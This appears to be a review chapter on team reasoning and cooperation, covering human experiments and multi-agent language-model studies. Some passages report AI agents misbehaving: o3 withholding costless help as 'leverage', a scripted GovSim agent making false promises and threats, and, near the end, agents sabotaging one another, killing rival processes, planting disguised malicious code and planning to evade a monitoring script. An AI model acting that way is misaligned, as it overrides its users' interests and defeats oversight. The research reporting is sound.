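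Sorting also helps in games with no fixed end. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* reports preregistered experiments in which pairing prosocial people with one another had a strong and lasting effect in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers on group formation and found that cooperators react strongly to free riders however the groups form. Cooperators were no more likely to end up with like-minded partners when people formed their own groups than when experimenters formed them, so people do not seem to be good at sorting themselves. This is a reason for caution about models such as Wang and Wu's, in which cooperative types prosper because they can find each other.

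### When the lowest contributor decides

A free rider in a public goods game reduces the total only by the contribution he withholds, unless others react to him. In a minimum-effort game, a single low contributor can lower everyone's payoff at once. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the classic experiment in 1990. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the *lowest* effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of his own effort.

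Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7, and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. If one player chooses 1 and the rest choose 7, he gets 70 cents and they get 10 cents each. He gains nothing by holding back, since he would have received $1.30 by choosing 7 too. The game is therefore a version of Hi-Lo with many players and seven options, and people choose low effort because they are unsure what the others will choose.

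In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort dropped to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort of 7.

Circumspect team reasoning can explain this difference. Suppose that team reasoners choose 7 and everyone else chooses 1. With these payoffs, choosing 7 is the better plan only if ω is above 0.5 for a pair or about 0.95 for a group of 15, the same thresholds as for the project that needed every member. An individual reasoner who thought each of the others would choose 7 with probability ω would face the same threshold, so we cannot tell from the experiment which way people reasoned. The experiment does show that a group can fail even when nobody would gain from free riding.

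Cooperation also falls as groups grow in some social dilemmas. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with two to nine players who could change their choices at any moment. They kept the main payoffs the same for every group size, including those for full cooperation and for defecting alone. Players cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three often reached full cooperation, but groups of four or more rarely did. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to players' greater uncertainty about one another in larger groups.

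Yet larger groups sometimes cooperate more. Li and Noussair (2023, *Conditional cooperation and group size*) had 66 students play single rounds of a public goods game and found average contributions of 4.9 tokens out of 20 in pairs, 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. The share of conditional cooperators was between 45% and 48% at every size, so Li and Noussair think people in larger groups expected others to contribute more.

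In this game, each contributed token returned 0.7 to every member, whatever the group's size, so it was worth 1.4 in total to a pair and 5.6 to a group of eight. If two people in a group of eight contributed all 20 of their tokens, each would get 28 even if the other six gave nothing, which is more than the 20 they could have kept. Larger groups can therefore tolerate more free riders if each contribution benefits everyone and its benefit doesn't depend on what others contribute.

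### Punishing and excluding free riders

In the standard game, contributors can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which hurts everyone. Gächter and Thöni let some groups punish individuals instead. After each round, members saw what each person had contributed and could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member. In random groups, this raised the average contribution from 9.5 to 16.4 tokens.

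The sorted groups of cooperators hardly used punishment and did just as well without it, contributing as much as the most successful random groups that could punish and losing no tokens to fines. The least cooperative sorted groups punished the most but contributed only 8.8 tokens, compared with 14.1 in the worst third of the random groups. Punishment therefore helped groups that mixed cooperators with free riders the most.

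Punishment is less effective when free riders can retaliate. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, ran 15 rounds of the standard public goods game with 336 students in York. In half of the conditions, members could punish one another at a rate of 1 to 3, and anyone they punished could then retaliate. Contributions were somewhat higher in these conditions, but not significantly. Members who had punished low contributors suffered about as much retaliation as those who had punished high contributors.

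Punishment also reduces the group's total, since each token spent on it destroys 4 tokens in all. A contributed token adds only 0.6 to that total, so the group breaks even only if each token spent on punishment brings in about 7 extra contributed tokens in later rounds. A team reasoner might still punish if she expected it to change behaviour that much, but the students seem to have punished for other reasons. Some of them played in teams of three who discussed each decision in an online chat. Kamei and Tabero found from these discussions that anger at low contributors drove much of the punishment, and that retaliation was also emotional.

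The members of each of these teams had a common payoff, discussed what "we" should do and made a joint decision. But each team shared the pot with three other teams, and the teams contributed, punished and retaliated much as individuals did. It therefore matters which group people identify with, because people who act as one agent within a small team can still free-ride on the larger group.

A group can also threaten to expel its free riders. In two studies, Kerr and colleagues found that this threat stopped people from following the example of a few free riders, but not when there were many, such as a majority. The threat may work better in smaller groups. For mutually assured team reasoners, expelling a free rider has an advantage over fining him. A fine may make him contribute without giving the others any reason to think that he reasons as they do. After an expulsion, those who remain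 may all have reason to trust one another.

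## Do AI agents reason as a team?

Some language models cooperate in most rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and others almost never do. These differences do not show whether the models reason as a team, because cooperation can have other causes. A model may cooperate because it was instructed to, or because its developers trained it to be helpful to everyone. When copies of one model play each other, they may also make the same choice because they are alike.

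### What would count as evidence

On Gold's account, an AI agent reasons as a team if "find the profile that maximises U and do your part" describes its choices better than rival descriptions do. Three games can separate some of the rivals. The first is Hi-Lo, and the second is Schelling's card game, with three 10s and a 9 that the players can tell apart only by number. In the third, two players each choose job A or job B. Each gets 3 if Player 1 chooses A and Player 2 chooses B, nothing if both choose B, and 2 otherwise.

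| How the agent chooses | Hi-Lo | Three 10s and a 9 | Two jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its part of the best joint plan | High | 9 | A as Player 1, B as Player 2 |
| Replies to a partner who picks at random | High | 10 | A |
| Assumes its partner will make the same choice | High | 9 | A |

Hi-Lo does not distinguish between these kinds of agents. The card game identifies agents that expect random play, and the jobs game also identifies those that expect their partners to copy them. An individual reasoner who thinks one step further would solve the jobs game too, so an agent has to pass both the card game and the jobs game to show team reasoning.

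A team reasoner does not have to predict her partner's choice, though a circumspect one has to know how likely the partner is to be on the team. Researchers can also change the game so that a different plan is best for the group. If the agent then acts as it did before, it was probably not following the best plan earlier.

### Public goods and Prisoner's Dilemmas

In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a public goods game with groups of seven agents for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, or a group without that option. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens, and three other ordinary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3) contributed 69% to 74%. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, contributed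 between 27% (o1-mini) and 63% (o3-mini at its highest setting). Only Llama contributed more than 90%, and the reasoning models averaged nearly half, so the summary people sometimes give, 90% against 40%, overstates the difference.

The prompts did not give the agents a goal, so instructions do not explain the difference. But Llama's stated reasons do not sound much like team reasoning. It wrote that contributing would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 to the contributor, so Llama would lose by contributing unless others rewarded it. It may have contributed to earn those rewards, or it may have misunderstood the game, as many of the people in Lausanne did. When o1-mini gave nothing, it explained that this maximised its own payoff, which is correct individual reasoning.

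All of these models are now old, and later results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models free-ride. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Extended reasoning made almost no difference for the two models tested both with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time in one mode and 40% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% of the time with extended reasoning and 29% without. Differences between developers and generations were much larger. Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5%.

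Affonso also found that Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time when the other player had just cooperated, and 4.5% of the time when the other player had just defected. In the standard version of the game, mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. Cooperating with a defector therefore raised the pair's average payoff from 1 to 2.5. A restricted or circumspect team reasoner trying to maximise that average should cooperate even with a known defector, unless it is defecting to discourage further defection. Opus 4.6's behaviour is closer to Sugden's theory, or to plain tit-for-tat.

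The last round is more revealing, because by then nobody can gain from teaching or reputation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first of ten rounds and never in the last, which is what we would expect from an individual reasoner that had been protecting its reputation. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. This could reflect team reasoning, a trained preference for fairness or, as Affonso notes, a failure to apply backward induction to cooperation. The estimates for these frontier models are rough, since each played only once against each scripted opponent in each game.

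Conditional cooperation also appears in a much smaller model. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asked versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 how much they would contribute given hypothetical average contributions by the rest of their group. The largest version gave about half a token more for each extra token the others gave, much like human conditional cooperators. Restricted team reasoners aiming for the highest average would have given everything regardless. The similarity to people did not generally extend to repeated play, where the Qwen models' contributions usually stayed flat or rose, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

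### When the best plan changes

In all of these games, the best plan for the group is to cooperate, so an agent that cooperates out of habit looks like a good team member. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the best plan is sometimes to contribute nothing. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left; otherwise they lose everything with probability p.

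Meeting the target leaves the players with 20 each on average. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40(1 − p), which is 36 when p is 0.1 and 4 when p is 0.9. A group that wants the highest average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and meet the target when p is above it.

Groups of identical agents mostly did not adjust their contributions to the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues tested five models, and all except Grok 4.20 gave close to 20 units per agent at every positive level of risk. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but it cannot explain contributions when there is no risk, which only lose the contributor money.

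| Units given by each agent | No risk | No risk, told that only its own cash matters | After the target was out of reach | After the target was met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The last two columns come from games in which one agent played with five scripted partners, who always gave 0 or always gave 4.

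Some of these models may still have been reasoning as a team, but towards a different goal. The original prompt told agents that the group "must" reach the target, so they may have taken the target itself as U. Huynh and colleagues replaced the loaded wording with neutral wording, and the four models that had contributed at zero risk still gave 18 units or more. But the neutral prompt still included a target. Haiku and Gemini nearly stopped contributing once the target was met or out of reach, as an agent that cared about the target would. Qwen and Grok kept contributing, which no sensible goal explains, but they may have miscounted because the prompt did not show a running total.

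Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly say which plan paid better at a given risk when researchers asked them separately, but they contributed about the same amount whatever the risk. GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted when told that only its own cash mattered, giving 7.7 units at a risk of 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9. Huynh and colleagues did not try telling agents that only the group's total mattered. That would have tested team reasoning more directly, because it would have fixed the group's objective, U, and left the agents to find the plan.

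### Helping when it costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave agents a group goal by instructing each one to cooperate and maximise the system's overall revenue. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. A public directory showed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send information for free, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent.

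An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so one that considered only its own payoff had no reason to send information or to refuse. A team reasoner should send it, because the best plan is obvious: ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit finished tasks. Scripted agents that followed this plan completed 204 tasks, the ceiling for the results below.

To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions. In one, software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In the other, software answered all the requests and the agents only had to make them and submit tasks.

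| Share of the ceiling | Ordinary play | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did well once it no longer had to decide whether to help, so it clearly understood the task. Its private notes suggest it withheld information on purpose. About 39% of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

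They also conclude that o3-mini withheld information, but the evidence for this is weaker. In ordinary play o3-mini answered 95% of requests, and its output dropped by two thirds when software took over making the requests. The software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of requests.

A bonus for sending, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the ceiling. A team reasoner would not have needed the bonus, because sending already raised the group's revenue. GPT-5-mini gained more from instructions that spelled out the plan in three steps, which doubled its output to 77% of the ceiling. It had been given the goal from the start, but a team reasoner is supposed to work out each member's part from the goal and do its own.

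The failures in this study are more informative than the successes. An agent told to maximise a group's revenue is not reasoning as a member of that group if it withholds costless help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's good results could come from team reasoning, but it may just have followed the instruction to cooperate. All eight models date from 2025, so the ranking may be out of date.

### When likeness passes for team reasoning

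In focal-point games, players are not told to cooperate, but identical models have an advantage unrelated to reasoning. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models the tasks that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants picked any option in one version and had to pick the same option as a partner in another. The score in the table is the chance that two participants match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

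| | Amsterdam: just pick | Amsterdam: match a partner | Nottingham: just pick | Nottingham: match a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Models from one family matched about as often as people, or more often. But people's scores rose sharply when they had to match, while the models scored nearly the same whether they were trying to match or only picking. Most of the models' success therefore came from similar preferences. In one task, the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People's score rose from 1.46 when picking to 4.33 when trying to match, mostly because they chose money. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when trying to match.

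More reasoning did not help either. When OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B reasoned longer, it often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes agents running on Qwen3 that kept repeating themselves without making progress because they were trying to solve a number problem and coordinate with other agents at the same time.

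A model that knows it is facing a copy of itself can also use that knowledge. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model played a single round without communicating. Each copy was instructed to maximise its own reward and knew that the other ran the same model. A score of 0 meant the pair did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and 1 meant the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player public goods game.

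A player can reach many of these high scores without team reasoning, by thinking "my copy will do whatever I do, so I should choose the option that has the highest payoff if we both choose it". Philosophers call this superrationality. Like team reasoning, it leads players to choose high in Hi-Lo and to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it starts from a forecast about the other player and gives no reason to cooperate with anyone who is not a copy.

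Games that require the players to choose different actions are a better test. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible outcome, because both copies tended to choose the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna did well. Two identical copies would struggle to do this without some difference between them, such as one being Player 1 and the other Player 2. The result is some evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna can find a joint plan with different roles, but it could also have predicted how its copy would act in the other role and chosen its own action in response.

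Similarity between agents visibly causes problems when they need to do different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name. In another experiment, each agent had to make something impressive. Although the agents could talk to each other, over half built one of the same two kinds of program.

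Anthropic also reports an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication in which the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. It does not say which model played or how often this happened. Agents this similar can look like a well-coordinated team while they all cooperate. But if they cooperate because the same model reacts to the same situation in the same way, a change that makes one agent stop cooperating will make them all stop, so having spare members does not protect the team.

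### Training agents on a shared result

Developers can train agents together and reward them all for the group's result, an approach called cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. MAGRPO, a 2025 method for language models, has several models produce many joint answers to a task and scores each one. It then reinforces what each model did in the answers that scored above average.

This makes U every agent's payoff, but it does not make the agents reason as a group. The earlier table of two unselfish players showed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between agents who care only about the average is still a version of Hi-Lo, where what each should do depends on what the other does. Agents in training can settle this by trial and error, arriving at a convention that works with their training partners, and they may never need to ask which plan is best.

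Coordination that agents learn with one set of partners may carry over poorly to new ones, as in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited number of hints, and the group scores up to 25 points. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues trained agents that scored about 24 with the partners they had trained with. When they paired agents from separate runs of the same training method, the average score was below 3. The agents in each run had developed their own code, in which a hint about colour, say, might be an instruction about which card to discard.

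Hu and colleagues then tried other-play, which shuffles interchangeable labels such as the colours during training so that agents cannot base a code on them. Together with one other training aid, it raised the score when separately trained agents played together to about 22.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* explains its training method with a game almost the same as Schelling's. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and win only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained in the ordinary way settle on one of the nine, which works with a training partner but earns only about 0.11 on average with a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random. Agents trained with other-play choose the tenth lever, as a team reasoner would. On Gold's account, such an agent could count as a team reasoner in these games even if it never deliberates,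 because "find the best plan that both of us could identify, and do your part" describes what it does. The agent still relies on its partner having learned to choose the same way.

### From games to teamwork

Telling agents that they are a team may not change how they reason. Teo compared cooperative, competitive and neutral wording in a public goods game and found no significant effect on average. Larger Qwen models contributed less under competitive wording, while smaller ones contributed more, perhaps because they did not understand it. Thom and colleagues' online experiment with people also found no detectable effect of team wording.

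Signs of rivalry may matter more. When Yadav and colleagues hid the other agents' revenues, along with public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, GPT-5-mini completed 49% more tasks and o3 completed 22% more. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer, possibly because it had been using the public information to coordinate. Because they hid several things at once, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from removing the comparison with others.

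There is less evidence on actual rivalry between groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also had two teams of two or three agents play each other, but only with small open models, because the leading models cost too much to run. Most models scored below the equilibrium benchmark in several types of game when they had two actions to choose from, and nearly all did in nearly every type when they had three.

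Cooperation in games is also a poor guide to how well agents work together on a real project. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were among the most cooperative models in Affonso's games. But when Anthropic had 80 agents build a computer game together, agents running on these models completed few of their requests to merge changes into the shared code. Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, mainly because each agent stayed out of the others' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

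Agents can fail in a similar way when they only have to talk. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, while facts held by only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. No agent had anything to gain from a wrong answer, but the best plan for the group required each agent to notice that it had information the others lacked, and to insist on it.

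## What happens when some AI agents free-ride or pursue other goals?

In most of the experiments so far, every agent ran on the same model and had the same instructions. Agents that work for different people will have different instructions, and some will serve only their own user. Such an agent may take too much, contribute too little or undo other agents' work, even if it isn't trying to make the group fail. The damage depends partly on the task and partly on whether the other agents keep cooperating, withdraw, retaliate or persuade it to cooperate.

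### One greedy agent and a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Five agents can therefore catch 10 tons each indefinitely, but if less than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good.

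Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a norm. They then added a fifth, which knew nothing of the norm and had instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. They ran this five times in each of three settings (fishing, grazing and pollution). The resource lasted the full year in 33% of runs, compared with 53% for ordinary groups of five, and the average amount collected per agent fell from 66 units to 35. However, the difference in survival is three runs out of fifteen, and nearly half of the ordinary groups failed too. In one successful run, the newcomer took a lot at first, but the original four persuaded it to take less.

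*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulation with one uncooperative agent in a group of four. A language model wrote this agent a month-by-month plan and revised it as the conversation went on. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour: taking too much, making false promises, threatening, grabbing first, hoarding out of fear, and punishing anyone who overfished. The table shows averages over all six.

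| | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative | Units per agent, all cooperative | Units per agent, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51 | 23 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

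Agents that took too much or grabbed first emptied the lake fastest, while the lake lasted longer with agents that made false promises. Careful planning also made the uncooperative agent more harmful. A first-draft plan reduced a combined measure of the group's health to about half its normal level, and the full method reduced it to 16%.

In principle, the other three could often have saved the lake. For example, one greedy plan was to take 25 units a month. If each of the others takes a quarter of the group's sustainable catch, the stock falls from 100 to 75, then to about 44, and collapses in the third month, by which time each of the three has caught about 27 units. If they instead cut their combined catch to 25 units a month, the stock never falls, and each catches 100 units over the year.

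Restricted team reasoning recommends the second plan. But the greedy agent would then catch 300 units, and if it insisted on catching more than 50 a month, the others could not prevent the collapse even by catching nothing.

Telling agents to be unselfish is not enough to produce such a plan. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated societies of agents and found that groups running on smaller models often survived longer when the agents started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved.

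Agents already share codebases, databases and computing power outside simulations. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues call these shared resources "artificial commons" in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. They argue that a society of agents won't be cooperative just because each agent behaves well. The paper sets out a position and a research agenda, and reports no experiment with free riders.

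Anthropic saw an example when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and each began checking up to 30 times a second whether its jobs could go through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that less considerate agents will quickly take more, so an operator can't solve this problem just by making its own agents considerate.

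### When contributors withdraw

A free rider in a public goods game cannot use up the pot, so the outcome depends more on whether the others keep contributing. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds of a version of the game that doubled all contributions. In a single round, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and o1 20%, so o1 free-rode most of the time.

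In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, the contribution rate started at about 58% and ended below 50%. The GPT-4o agents contributed less as the rounds went on, and their contributions fell more steeply in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents increased their contributions somewhat, but not enough to offset the decline. They earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, yet groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. Average earnings were 3,932 points in groups of only GPT-4o and 740 in groups of only o1.

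GPT-4o therefore behaved much like the conditional cooperators in experiments with people. It had no way to punish o1 except by withdrawing. In separate one-off games, it paid to punish someone who had mistreated a third party in 98% of trials, but in only 13% when it was the victim.

As in the standard game with people, three contributors would do better to keep contributing despite one free rider than to stop, since each gets back 1.5 points for every point they each give. Two contributors would only break even.

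Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that models differ in how much free riding they tolerate. They asked three models to write strategies for a "collective" or a "selfish" player in a four-player public goods game, then turn them into code. The typical collective strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to contributing if at least one of the other three players had contributed in the previous round. Those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came closest to contributing only if all three had. If one player didn't contribute in the first round, a player following that stricter rule exactly would stop contributing in the second, even though the three players other than the free rider could still profit from continuing.

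### As the selfish share grows

Willis and colleagues mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4 to 256. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's groups did much worse when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because until the last round its selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' did. The label a user gives an agent can therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior.

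In a second game, everyone benefited if at least half of the group contributed. To do well, Claude groups needed about 40% collective strategies, GPT groups about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%. Groups could therefore do well with a large selfish minority or even a small selfish majority, partly because not everyone had to contribute and partly because some selfish strategies contributed anyway.

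Groups with no spare contributions fail much more easily. In the collective-risk game described earlier, six players reach the target of 120 units exactly if each gives 20. Huynh and colleagues found that in groups that mixed different models, one agent that gave nothing in the last round could make such a group fail. If it held back 2 units and the risk of losing everything was 0.9, each other player's expected payoff fell from 20 to 2, and its own fell to 2.2. Groups that had been giving more than necessary could absorb the shortfall.

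Selfish agents may also spread because they earn more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users whose agents had earned more. The table shows the resulting population after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| | Public goods | Half must contribute | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
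| **Groups of 4:** collective agents | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Groups of 4:** welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Groups of 64:** collective agents | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| **Groups of 64:** welfare | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Small groups do better partly because some of them contain no selfish agents. If half of the users choose collective agents and groups form at random, about one in sixteen groups of four contains only collective agents, and its success gives others a reason to copy it. Groups of 64 almost never contain only collective agents.

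Huynh and colleagues found that population size also affects whether free riding spreads. Within a group of six, whoever contributes least always earns most, since all six face the same risk. The model that contributed least therefore spread when they simulated imitation in a population of only six. In a population of 30, agents could also copy members of more successful groups, so a model that gave its exact fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

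### How many agents does it take to flip a convention?

Even when no agent gains by free-riding, a stubborn minority can also change what a group does. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings, usually five, yet whole populations settled on one letter.

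The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed to flip the convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B. Populations running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one convention even without any such agents. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

An agent informed of the true share of committed agents would have no individual reason to switch until that share reached half. But agents with short memories can switch at a much lower share. If a quarter of the population is committed, about a tenth of the others will have met committed agents in at least three of their last five meetings. If they switch, the remaining agents meet the new letter more often, which can lead more of them to switch. Chance meetings cannot explain a threshold of 2%, which must result mostly from the model's own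 bias towards the new letter.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff however many others cooperate, so it is harder to move a population from defection to cooperation than in games where cooperating is the better choice when others cooperate too. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated both kinds of game with agents who copied those with higher payoffs. In the games where cooperating was better if others cooperated, a committed minority of about 15% brought everyone to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where any agent could meet any other, committed cooperators had little effect. They did shift the population to cooperation when some agents had many more neighbours than others, or when agents followed a different rule for copying.

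A group playing a Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to move toward defection than toward cooperation, because individual incentives already favour defection. Free riders can also tip a group of conditional cooperators into defecting, much as a minority can flip a convention, because each conditional cooperator cooperates only if enough of the others do.

Team reasoners may be even easier to move to a new convention than individual reasoners. Suppose that a known share c of the population will always use the new convention and that everyone else can switch together. If the two conventions are equally good, team reasoners should switch however small c is, because then everyone uses the same convention.

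Suppose the old convention pays 2 per match and the new one pays 1, as in Hi-Lo, and a share c of agents always follows the new one. The average payoff is 2(1 − c)² + c² if the other agents keep the old convention and 1 if they switch. Team reasoners who count everyone's payoffs should therefore switch once c exceeds one third. An individual reasoner who expected the others to keep the old convention would not switch until c exceeded two thirds. A stubborn minority can therefore prevail at a smaller size when the other people or agents care about the whole group, including the stubborn members.

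The minority's position in the network also affects the threshold. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that behaved like four older models. On a network where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest connections.

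Even for one model, there is no single safe number of dissenters, because the share needed to change a convention can depend heavily on the direction of the change. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a pair of conventions in which 3% of a population of agents running on a DeepSeek model could force a switch from one to the other, but reversing it would have taken more than 63%. Switching by way of a third convention sometimes reduced the size of the minority needed, although fewer than a tenth of these two-step routes reduced the total across both steps.

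### Three agents and one codebase

In these games, agents could agree on a plan without disobeying anyone, but in one case from Anthropic's August 2026 experiments they could not. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to migrate the same Python program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

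With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would ignore it.

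Anthropic classified the conflicts that ended as ending by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, or by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. Most with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

The 98% measures how the conflicts ended, not how peaceful they were. The greater skill of agents running on the Mythos models also made them quicker to use force. They often locked out their rivals first, and in some episodes they later restored access and agreed to a truce.

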